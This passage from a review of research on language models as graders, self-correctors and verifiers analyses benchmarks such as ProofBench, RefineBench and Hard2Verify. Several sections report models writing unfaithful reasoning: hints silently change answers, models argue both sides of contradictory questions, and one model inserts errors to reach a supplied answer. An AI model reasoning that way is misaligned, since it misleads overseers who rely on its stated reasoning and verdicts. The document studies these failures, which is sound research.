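| GPT-5 | 0.48 | 0.59 | −0.63 | +0.98 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.53 | 0.43 | −0.08 | +1.50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.48 | 0.32 | −0.10 | +1.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.43 | 0.31 | −0.92 | +1.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.28 | 0.08 | +1.04 | +2.92 |

The best grader with both the reference solution and the marking scheme scored 0.69, and the best grader without them, GPT-5 Mini, scored 0.53. The last four models in the table graded worse with both materials than without them. Small differences mean little with only 48 candidates, but each of these four also became much more generous, by 1.6 to 2.8 points.

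Kimi K2.5's scores for one geometry proof show how this can happen. The expert gave the proof 2 points out of 7. In 16 blind attempts, Kimi gave it 1.94 on average and identified four faults, including a false claim that a shape was a rectangle. With the materials, it gave the full 7 points every time. The marking scheme gives points for proving that a point *M* is the center of a particular circle. The proof states this conclusion, and Kimi awarded the points, although the faults it had found when grading blind were in the argument for it.

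Ospanov and colleagues explain that a marking scheme divides grading into separate decisions about each item. A weak grader looks for the right words and awards the points, without considering that an early mistake may invalidate everything after it. Stronger graders can make this error too. Gemini 3 Pro penalized one proof for defining its main object wrongly, but then gave full credit for the later steps that used it. It usually gave the proof a 6, while the expert gave it a 0. These errors can't be attributed entirely to the materials, because graders who had them were also told to award points item by item, while graders without them were told to give the whole proof a single score.

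The materials made GPT-5 stricter on ProofBench, where it graded proofs by other models, and more lenient on Trojan-Bench, where it graded damaged copies of the reference solution. Its bias fell from +1.03 to +0.30 on ProofBench and rose from −0.63 to +0.98 on Trojan-Bench. The prompts differed, but one would expect this pattern from a grader that partly relies on resemblance to the reference, since a copy with one broken step looks more like the reference than most model-written proofs do.

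The planted errors also show why agreement with experts can't by itself separate finding an error from knowing how many points to deduct for it. One problem is to prove that, when *n* is a large enough odd number, all the digits of *nᵏ* in base 2*n* are greater than a given number. One solution with a planted error covers the first *k* digits but never shows that there are no others, and the marking scheme deducts one point for this. A blind grader that spots the gap and deducts three points is further from the expert's score than one that misses it and gives full marks. To find out whether graders notice such errors, an evaluator would have to ask them where the error is and check their answer separately from the score.

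The wording of the prompt makes a difference even when the grading materials are the same. Ospanov and colleagues tried ProofAutoGrader, a prompt from the work on IMO-GradingBench, another benchmark for graders of olympiad proofs. It supplies a reference solution and guidelines, and warns graders about solutions that only "pretend" to be correct. Its general scale describes only the scores 0, 1, 6 and 7, although a problem's own guidelines take precedence. In single runs, all four models tested with it agreed less with the experts than they did with ProofGrader's prompt, which uses the whole range. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, scored 0.52 with ProofAutoGrader and 0.64 with ProofGrader's prompt. The lack of general descriptions for scores between 1 and 6 may explain the lower agreement, since many planted errors were meant to leave a proof with a middling score.

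Another procedure, MABGrader, gave better results from the same materials. It has the model write a defense of every possible score from 0 to 7, then judge which is most convincing. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's QWK from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its bias from +1.38 to +0.34. Some of the improvement may come from strictness, because the procedure picks the lower score when two defenses seem equally good. In one case, the model found both a lenient and a strict reading of an algebra mistake convincing, and it matched the expert's score of 5 only because of this tie-break.

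### What fine-tuning improved

Ospanov and colleagues also trained two small models to grade, using 200 solutions in which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted errors. The training examples included grading with and without the materials. Qwen3.5-9B's QWK rose from 0.02 to 0.35 with the materials and from 0.06 to 0.07 without them. Its bias with the materials fell from +3.23 to +0.27, so it no longer gave nearly every candidate a high score. The larger Qwen3.5-27B's QWK rose from 0.36 to 0.47 with the materials and from −0.11 to 0.06 without them.

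Two findings in the appendix make it less certain that training can teach a model to use a reference but not to check a proof. First, the training data included other damaged solutions to the same six problems. When the researchers left those problems out, the 9B model's QWK with the materials rose only to 0.23, so over a third of the original gain depended on having seen the problems. Second, on ProofBench, the trained 9B model also improved without the materials, from 0.47 to 0.53. Its bias without them fell from +1.98 to +0.93, so here too it may have learned more about the scale than about finding errors.

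Before training, the 9B model had a QWK on ProofBench of 0.47 blind and 0.70 with the materials, a reference gain of 0.23. On the planted errors, it scored 0.06 and 0.02, a gain of −0.04. QWK pools all the problems, so on ProofBench a grader can get some credit just by giving lower marks on harder problems. ProofBench also has many proofs that are either plainly hopeless or complete, while a solution with a planted error looks sound almost everywhere. An evaluator who had tested this model only on ProofBench would have concluded that a reference solution and a marking scheme make it a fairly good grader of proofs.

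## Giving the answer, or a hint of it, to a model that must solve or correct

Evaluators can also give a model a little help in solving a problem or correcting its own earlier attempt, then measure how well it does the rest.

### Telling a model that it is wrong

Several papers from 2023 reported that language models could correct their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that some of these papers had used the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising. They ran the same procedure with and without the key. A model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. When they used the key, they stopped the revision as soon as the answer was right; otherwise, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

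| Model | Questions | First answer | Revised with labels | Revised without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense, 5 options | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense, 5 options | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The labels protect right answers from revision, and they also send the model back to its wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right and *h* the share of those that unaided revision spoils. Let *r* and *u* be the shares of wrong answers that the model repairs with and without labels. Then

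accuracy with labels = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*

accuracy without labels = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*u*

gain from labels = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(*r* − *u*)

The term *ah* is the number of points lost when the model changes right answers to wrong ones. For GPT-3.5 on the common-sense questions, the whole gain is 47.9 points. The model originally scored 75.8 points, and it can have kept at most 41.8 of them when it revised without help. So *ah* is at least 34 points, which means the model changed at least 45 percent of its right answers to wrong ones.

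Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their reasoning was correct. The request for a review may also have led the models to change their answers. Llama 2's accuracy on the mathematics questions fell from 62 percent to 36.5, 30.5 and 41.5 percent with three different wordings of that request.

The labelled results are weaker evidence that models can repair their reasoning. On a question with five options, telling the model that its answer is wrong leaves four. Random guessing among the remaining options would find the right answer a quarter of the time in the first round and half of the time by the end of the second. This would have raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8 to 87.9 percent, close to the 89.7 it reached. It would have raised GPT-4 from 82 to 91 percent, well above the 85.5 it reached.

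Ruling out a wrong answer hardly helps on the mathematics questions, yet GPT-3.5 corrected about 35 percent of its wrong answers to them. But each revision is also a new attempt, and some new attempts succeed even when the model hasn't identified its mistake. When Huang and colleagues took the most common of nine separate answers, without any labels, an earlier version of GPT-3.5 rose from 76.7 to 88.2 percent on the same questions.

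*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compares labels with voting on three Llama models, of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999, one method of revising with labels reached 14, 20 and 58 percent, while a majority vote over ten answers reached 15, 21 and 58 percent. On the four-option questions of GPQA, the same labels gave 39, 61 and 69 percent, against 23, 31 and 56 percent for voting. This pattern would be expected if much of a label's value comes from the options it eliminates. Elimination doesn't explain the whole advantage, because the largest model also did better with labels than with voting on hard free-answer problems from MATH (72 against 61 percent).

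Models don't fully use elimination when told that an answer is wrong. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave solvers up to ten attempts at each question. Llama 4 Maverick, told only that its answer was wrong, ended at about 86 percent on GPQA, although trying each option in turn would have given 100 percent by the fourth attempt. On other multiple-choice tests, the researchers saw models return to the same one or two options however often they were told that these were wrong.

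More detailed feedback helped. GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution, explained what was wrong with each attempt. This raised Maverick to 96.5 percent on GPQA, and from about 47 to 73.3 percent on AIME. A filter masked the final answer in the feedback but left the intermediate steps, so a solver sometimes had to do little more than finish a worked solution. Even so, after ten attempts the best solvers were still 15 to 25 percent below the accuracy on AIME that they would have reached by using all the feedback, so telling a model that its answer is wrong, and even roughly why, doesn't guarantee that it can fix it.

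### What changed with reasoning models

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the main later test of unaided revision. It has 1,000 problems from 11 fields. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and a response passes only if it meets all of them. Models had five turns. In one condition they revised without help, and in the other they were told after each turn which criteria they had failed.

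| Model | First turn | Fifth turn, no help | Fifth turn, told what failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Unaided revision no longer did the damage it did with GPT-3.5, but it helped very little. The feedback behind the last column contained much more than a label. Models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, with people reviewing them, so a failed criterion could reveal part of the answer or a requirement that the question never stated. The last column therefore doesn't prove that these models can fix almost anything once they know what is wrong.

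Lee and colleagues also showed Gemini the whole checklist without telling it which items it had failed, and it reached 75.8 percent. Revising with full feedback had scored 63.4 points higher than revising alone, so 44.5 of those points came from seeing the criteria and 18.9 from learning which ones the response had missed. When models received feedback on only half of the items, they fixed those and still struggled with the rest.

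*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that added correction steps helped reasoning models only a little, and suggests this may be because the models already review their work before answering. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) gives some direct support for this explanation. The researchers planted errors in models' reasoning while the models were still working. Every model recovered at times, but only DeepSeek-R1 avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy. Comparing first and revised answers misses corrections made before the first answer. In *RefineBench*, R1 also used about 70 percent fewer reasoning tokens for its revisions than in the first turn.

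GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 are now more than a year old, and results from 2026 are somewhat more favorable to unaided revision. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that unaided revision improved on a single attempt, most consistently on tasks with easily checked results, such as those with explicit constraints. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model repaired 86.3 percent of deliberately corrupted responses without feedback and 95.6 percent with it. A small model repaired 42.7 percent without feedback and 77.9 percent with it. On more natural data, feedback raised the large model's rate from 70 to 89 percent and the small model's from 26 to 53 percent. The large model evidently found most of the deliberately introduced problems without feedback, but missed more of the natural ones.

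### Pointing to the mistake

A model given only a label must find the mistake as well as repair it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) separated the two tasks, using 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically. For four of the five kinds of puzzle, people marked the first wrong step, with almost perfect agreement. A program marked it for the fifth.

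GPT-4 was the best at finding mistakes, correctly naming the step with the mistake or reporting no mistake in 52.9 percent of cases. Its performance depended heavily on the prompt. When it reasoned about each step before judging it, GPT-4 scored 90.7 percent on puzzles about swapped objects and 10.3 percent on logical deduction. Checking every step separately gives a model more chances to report a mistake that isn't there, and accuracy on solutions without mistakes fell as the checking became more elaborate.

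To test repair, the researchers kept the steps before the mistake and had PaLM 2 replace the wrong step, with up to eight tries to produce a different one. The model then continued from the new step to a new answer. For comparison, they did the same from a randomly chosen point.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers lost, true location |
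|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck and that models can correct a mistake once they know where it is. Giving the true location helped, but on every puzzle more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong. Restarting from a random point fixed 29 to 59 percent as many answers as restarting from the true location. PaLM 2 was also never told that the discarded step was wrong, and never saw that step again. The experiment shows that the model could often produce a better continuation from a sound starting point, which is a more modest skill than working out what went wrong.

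Some solutions reached the right answer despite a faulty step, and rewriting that step could make the answer wrong. The overall benefit therefore depends on the model's initial accuracy. Tyen and colleagues calculated that, on the swapped-objects task, the procedure would raise an initial accuracy of 50 percent to 68.6 percent but lower one of 99 percent to 92.8 percent.

Giving a model a correct solution to compare against helps it find mistakes but does not make the task easy. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six models to find the first wrong step in faulty solutions to school problems and to harder competition problems, with and without a reference solution. With one, Llama 3.1 405B improved from 49.9 to 62.4 percent on the school problems and from 24.1 to 39.5 percent on the competition problems. GPT-4o improved from 54.5 to 63.6 percent and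 from 39.3 to 43.7 percent.

The gains are modest because a student's steps often have no counterpart in the reference. When the models first rewrote the reference to follow the student's approach, Llama's score on the harder problems rose again, to 47.9 percent. A model's ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to its ability to locate the mistake. A grader that silently solves the question might detect that the final answer is wrong but still fail to find the error in the work.

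A hint about where an error is can be worse than no hint if it comes from the model itself. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) had three older models point to the errors in their own wrong solutions and then try again. With these hints, GPT-3.5 corrected 26 of its 168 wrong solutions, down from 45 without them, and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 19 of 148, down from 43. DeepSeek corrected 8 of 30, up from 5, but these numbers are too small to mean much. Li nevertheless describes the hints as harmful to all three models.

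### Supplying the answer and asking for the reasoning

A model given the final answer may still have to explain how to reach it. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used such explanations as training data. The researchers had the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J try to solve each training question with written reasoning. Where it failed, they marked the correct answer in the prompt and asked for reasoning again, a step they call *rationalization*. They kept the reasoning if it ended in the correct answer, removed the hint, and trained the model as if it had found the solution without help. Then they repeated the process with the improved model.

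On common-sense questions with five options, this method reached 72.5 percent with rationalization and 68.8 percent without it. On school mathematics, the figures were 10.7 and 10.1 percent. The gain may have been smaller in mathematics because rationalization produced so little reasoning that passed the filter. In the final round on the common-sense questions, the model solved 78.2 percent of the training set unaided, and rationalization added 8.5 percent, about two fifths of what was left. In mathematics it added 0.5 percent, less than one in a hundred of the problems the model had failed. To justify an option in a list, a model only has to write something plausible that ends with that option, whereas a calculation has to arrive at the number.

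The filter checks only the final answer, so it is much less effective once the answer is in the prompt. Zelikman and colleagues found reasoning that amounted to saying that the answer must have a certain property, the marked option has it, and that option is therefore correct. Each such argument reached the right answer without supporting it. The researchers describe filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem.

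A mathematical derivation can go wrong in the same way. When Srivatsa and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Math the reference solution and had it correct a student's solution, it often left the student's mistake in place and introduced new errors in later steps to reach the known answer. In one case it gave *x* several contradictory values. Working alone, the same model solved that problem correctly, including the step the student had got wrong.

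We can express the difference between deriving an answer and justifying one as a ratio:

odds after the derivation = odds before × P(derivation if the answer is right) / P(derivation if the answer is wrong)

Suppose that $280 has an even chance of being the correct bookstore total. A solver working alone finds the correct total 60 percent of the time. If $280 is wrong, the solver might still reach it 2 percent of the time by making the exact mistake that produces it. The solver is therefore 30 times as likely to reach $280 when it is correct as when it is wrong, so reaching it raises the probability that $280 is correct to 97 percent. Now suppose that the solver is given $280 and has to justify it. If it writes a convincing derivation for 95 percent of right answers and 80 percent of wrong ones, the ratio is 1.19, and a convincing derivation raises the probability to only 54 percent. The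 derivation may read equally well whether the solver worked alone or was given the total. To estimate the ratio, an evaluator also has to supply wrong answers and see how often the model refuses or fails to justify them.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests misleading hints. A model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. The researchers then add a line in which a Stanford professor favors a different option, chosen at random, and examine the cases where the model switches to it. A switch suggests that the hint changed the answer, though the model might have switched on a second run anyway. Another model then judges whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

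When a hint changes a model's answer, the written reasoning often doesn't show it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which the answer changes to match the hint while the reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions it. The hint has affected the answer without passing through the written steps. *Thought Branches* (2025) also considers subtler effects. A hint might make each sentence slightly more favorable to one option, until the conclusion seems to follow. The researchers look for such effects by restarting the reasoning from different points.

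*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that written reasoning can be faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its answer, even if it doesn't mention the hint. But a model can accurately describe why the professor's option seemed right without having checked whether it was.

Models also justify contradictory answers without any hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. The researchers have preliminary evidence that this happens because models lean toward "yes" or "no" on certain questions and write the argument to fit.

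### Choosing perfectly among many attempts

An evaluator can also use the correct answer without putting it in the prompt. The model makes many attempts, and the evaluator uses the answer key to pick a correct one whenever there is one. If these picks are correct much more often than the model's own, the model can generate correct answers but fails to recognize them.

The method is useless when random guessing is likely to find the right answer. For example, eight random guesses at a four-option question include the right option 90 percent of the time. The method works better for computer programs, because a random program almost never passes a proper set of tests.

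Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, studied whether many attempts by a small model can replace one attempt by a large model. In their most detailed analysis, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote up to 500 programs for each task and also wrote the tests for choosing among them. A selection rule called CodeT picked one program based on which groups of programs behaved consistently on those tests. The chosen program counted as correct if it passed separate hidden tests.

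Suppose a model writes ten programs, three of them correct. The three correct programs and two faulty ones pass and fail the same generated tests, and the other five share a different pattern of results. A selector that could identify the correct programs would always succeed. A selector that had only the test results could at best choose the group containing the correct programs, then pick one from it at random, with a 60 percent chance of success. If CodeT chooses the other group, it has no chance of success. Of this failure, 60 percent is due to poor use of the tests and 40 percent to tests that can't tell the correct programs from the two faulty ones. If none of the ten programs had been correct, the failure would be due entirely to generation.

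The table divides all tasks in this way, with 500 programs per task. Rows may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Benchmark | Correct program chosen | Poor use of the tests | Tests can't tell programs apart | No correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 7.7% | 8.9% | 57.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 7.0% | 18.6% | 19.7% |

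On LiveCodeBench, better selection could add at most 16.6 points, because most tasks had no correct program to select. On BigCodeBench, by these figures, the lack of a correct program accounts for slightly more of the failures than the generated tests do, although Galanti and colleagues describe the tests as the main limit. The tests do matter more there than on the other benchmarks.

The column for poor use of the tests probably overstates what a better rule could achieve, because the 60 percent in the example assumes that the selector knows which group contains the correct programs. If one group passes the first six tests, the other passes the last six, and some of the tests are wrong, a selector can't reliably choose the right group without the answer key.

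Replacing the 7B model that generates CodeT's tests with a 32B model changed accuracy by only 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 on HumanEval+. The researchers infer that the generated tests leave out behavior that matters, whatever the model's size. But the tests caused the least trouble on these two benchmarks, and the comparison doesn't include BigCodeBench.

Perfect selection also helps show whether a larger model can solve more tasks or is only more reliable on those a smaller model can solve too. On BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy with one attempt rises from 41.3 percent for the 3B model to 56.6 percent for the 32B model, but the share of tasks each solves at least once in 50 attempts is almost the same, at 75.6 and 75.5 percent. The larger model is therefore more reliable on the tasks that both can solve. On LiveCodeBench, the share solved at least once rises from 30.3 to 42.9 percent,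 so the larger model can solve tasks that the smaller one probably can't.

A model may be able to solve a task even when none of its programs passes. In a separate experiment on LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-27B used the expected code format in only about a quarter of its attempts, and the rest all failed. For 93 of the 175 tasks, none of its 50 attempts was in the right format. A perfect selector would count all 93 as failures to generate a solution, whether or not the model had worked one out.

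## Tests of checking in which no answer is supplied

A grader with the correct answer in its prompt can do well just by comparing answers. To test checking directly, researchers can hide the correct answer from the grader and use it only to score the grader's verdicts. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 did this. Their results also bear on the broader claim that checking work is easier than producing it, which proposals for supervising very capable AI systems depend on.

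### Choosing among one's own answers

If a model checks better than it solves, it should be able to raise its score by writing several answers and choosing the best. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this on 14 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and versions of Llama 3. Each model wrote several answers to a question, then saw them together and picked one. The researchers compared its picks with answers drawn at random from the same sets, so any difference in score came from the choosing.

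The tasks were school mathematics, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and following instructions. Only 2 of the 55 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement (the paper counts 56, but GPT-4 Turbo has no result on one task). The larger improvement was 3.2 points, for Llama 2 70B on trivia. The chat version of the same model lost 5.9 points on mathematics, so picking at random would have scored higher.

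The test left little room for improvement, though. The researchers used a sampling method that favors a model's most probable answers, and when all the answers to a question are the same, choosing among them can't change the score. GPT-4 Turbo already scored 93.6 percent on the mathematics questions before it chose among its answers.

Jiang and colleagues also tried wrong answers that were easier to reject. On trivia, they replaced each wrong answer with the right answer to a different question, and on mathematics they multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100. Choosing then helped more, and on trivia it beat unaided answering by a large margin. The models could evidently reject an absurd answer more easily than one of their own mistakes.

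### Checking proofs one step at a time

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, took 80 problems from ten recent mathematical olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions in separate steps. They kept 200 solutions, most of them to open-ended problems, with 1,860 steps in total. A team of 52 people, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, marked every step as right or wrong. Even with the official solutions, the team needed an average of 90 minutes per solution. A step was wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked a proper justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. By this standard, 58.1 percent of the steps were right, but only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step.

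The researchers then tested 29 graders without the official solutions. The table shows six of them. The agreement column is calculated from the two columns before it. For the last column, the graders were prompted to give only the first wrong step.

| Grader | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Agreement on all steps | First mistake found in flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 62.7% |
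| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 84.1% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 80.8% | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 74.9% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 63.0% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 61.4% | 1.3% |

Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing it. For this comparison, each of the three models checked its own solutions. The *solve rate* is the share of steps that the human markers judged right, and the *verification rate* is the share of steps on which the model's verdict agreed with the markers' verdict. The verification rate was higher than the solve rate for all three models, with exceptions on only a few problems.

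A model can reach a high verification rate without checking anything, however. If it accepts every step, it agrees with the markers on exactly the steps that are right, so its verification rate equals its solve rate. Let *s* be the share of steps that are right, *a* the share of right steps that the model accepts and *r* the share of wrong steps that it rejects. Then

verification rate − solve rate = (1 − *s*)*r* − *s*(1 − *a*)

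The difference between a model's percent agreement and the percentage of steps that are right is positive whenever the model rejects more wrong steps than right ones. Llama 3.3 70B would pass a test that required only a positive difference on the full set of solutions, with 61.4 percent agreement against 58.1 percent of steps right, even though it accepted nine out of ten wrong steps.

Under the marking rule, spotting one mistake can also count many times. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and all the steps after the fourth rely on a mistake made there. Only the first three steps are correct, so the solve rate is 30 percent. A model that spots the mistake and rejects steps four to ten has a verification rate of 100 percent, while one that misses it and accepts every step has a rate of 30 percent.

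Verdicts on whole solutions are better evidence. GPT-5 rejected at least one step in 148 of the 158 flawed solutions and accepted every step in 36 of the 42 sound ones. Only about a fifth of the three models' solutions were sound, so GPT-5 recognized a failed proof much more often than the models wrote a successful one. Some of its rejections may have been for the wrong reason, because a mistaken objection to any step was enough to reject a solution. When it had to name the first wrong step, it succeeded in 99 of the 158 flawed solutions.

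The weaker graders failed by accepting nearly everything. Pandit and colleagues observe that models better at solving hard problems tended to be better graders, and suggest that checking may require some ability to solve. These failures would have been hard to predict from results with a reference. In Krumdick and colleagues' test of single responses, Llama 3.3 70B with the human reference agreed with human markers more closely than any other grader. In *Hard2Verify*, without a reference, it found the first mistake in 2 of the 158 flawed solutions. The *Hard2Verify* problems were also much harder, so the missing reference explains only part of the difference.

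More reasoning improved the checking. For gpt-oss-120B, the harmonic mean of the first two columns rose from 61.5 percent at low reasoning effort to 74.6 percent at high effort. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort attempts hardly helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B. This suggests that those attempts kept missing the same faults, since a vote would have corrected random errors.

### Whose mistakes a grader catches

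*Variation in Verification* by Zhou and colleagues covers more ordinary questions, from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. Fourteen open models and GPT-4o answered the questions, and each then graded answers by all 15. An answer counted as right if its final result was right, even if the reasoning was wrong.

The share of right answers that graders accepted rose steadily as the questions got easier, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. A grader that silently solves each question itself would also accept more right answers on easier questions, because it accepts a right answer only when it solves the question.

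The strength of the model that wrote an answer mainly affected how often graders rejected wrong answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17 percent of those by Qwen3-32B. Weaker models more often made easily visible errors, such as contradicting themselves. A stronger model might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there.

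The reference gain must therefore depend on whose answers the grader sees. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 95 percent of right answers from either model, then on an even mix of right and wrong answers it would grade 81.5 percent of Llama's and 56 percent of Qwen3's correctly. If it could match answers to the reference perfectly, supplying the correct answer would add 18.5 points for Llama's answers and 44 for Qwen3's, although the grader's ability is the same in both cases.

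Better solvers were generally better graders, but not at every level of difficulty. On questions of medium difficulty, the correlation between solving and grading was above 0.9. On hard questions, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) leveled off at about 65 percent in mathematics as solvers improved, and hardly rose in the other subjects. Graders did worse than chance on hard questions about texts, which can happen when a grader silently solves the question itself and makes many of the same mistakes as the candidate.

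Lu and colleagues asked how useful such verdicts are in practice, in a study of 37 models and nine benchmarks. If a solver keeps answering until a grader accepts, its accuracy approaches the grader's precision (the share of accepted answers that are right). They define

verifier gain = precision − solver's accuracy

Verifier gain avoids the problem with the verification rate. A grader that accepts every answer from a solver with 90 percent accuracy is right 90 percent of the time, but its verifier gain is zero. In experiments with up to ten attempts per question, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

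Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking answers by other models in their family, and most from checking answers by models from other families. Better solvers gained no more from checking their own answers than weaker solvers did. Training for reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' solving accuracy by 35.4 points but made them less useful as checkers of their own answers.

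One explanation is that these models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, against 1 to 2 percent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Another explanation is that a model is more likely to accept reasoning like its own. The more a candidate's solutions resembled the grader's own, the more wrong ones the grader accepted.

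A strong model's verifier gain is larger when it checks models from other families than when it checks itself, partly because many of those models are weaker solvers. If a grader accepts 95 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them, its verifier gain is 28 points with a solver that is right 40 percent of the time. The gain is under 7 points with a solver that is right 90 percent of the time, because there are few wrong answers to remove.

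*Hard2Verify* also shows how hard it is to separate a model's bias toward its own solutions from the quality of those solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught fewer wrong steps in its own solutions than in those of the other two models, but GPT-5 also caught the fewest in Gemini's, so Gemini's errors may be harder to spot. There is clearer evidence of bias in how Gemini judged correct steps, since it accepted 93 percent of its own correct steps and 85 percent of GPT-5's.

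### Recognizing a fact without recalling it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested whether language models can recognize facts they can't recall, as people often do with names. They used invented facts that no model could have seen, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on paraphrases of 150 such facts and tested them during training. They counted a model as able to verify a fact if it accepted the true statement and rejected a false one, and as able to generate the fact if it answered the open question correctly.

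All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to generate the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

The same gap appears in commercial models for facts with little coverage. When asked for the scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80 percent of right ones and rejected 88 percent of wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of 84 percent. It could have reached only 75 percent by silently comparing each score with its own answer, so it must have used other information, perhaps a partial memory such as which team won.

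Recognition of this kind can lead to errors because a claim can seem familiar if it was once true or is nearly true. When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer when generating but still accepted the old one as well. In questions about the weekly Billboard song chart, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were less likely to reject a song that had held the position in a neighboring week than another song from the top ten. More reasoning didn't close the gap between generating and verifying, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

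These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, who found that checking helped little on knowledge questions. But those questions were multiple choice, so a solver already saw the right answer among the options and only had to recognize it. The wrong candidates in that study were also answers a model had chosen. Davidson's team instead compared recognition with open recall, and used wrong candidates that did not come from the model under test.

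### Judging a solution by what it helps to solve

A grader who can't judge a solution directly might still be able to test whether it helps solve related problems. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a research-level mathematics problem with a candidate solution, then asked it to solve a related problem whose answer was known. They scored the candidate by the share of such attempts that succeeded. The reasoning is that a correct solution contains a method that carries over, while a wrong one misleads the model or doesn't help.

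One problem requires counting the left cells, which are certain sets in an algebraic structure known as type D₈. There are 11,504 of them. One wrong candidate solution correctly identifies left cells as the objects to count, but mistakes them for a different kind of object and gives the answer 170. A related problem is the same question for type E₇, and a model that copies the candidate's mistake will get that wrong too.

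University mathematicians wrote 70 such problems, each with up to two related problems. The researchers collected four right and five wrong model-written solutions per problem. GPT-OSS-120B reached an AUC of 0.714 when it graded the solutions directly and 0.796 when the researchers scored them by usefulness. The 20B version reached 0.690 and 0.792. Each method used 64 runs per candidate, so extra computing doesn't explain the difference.

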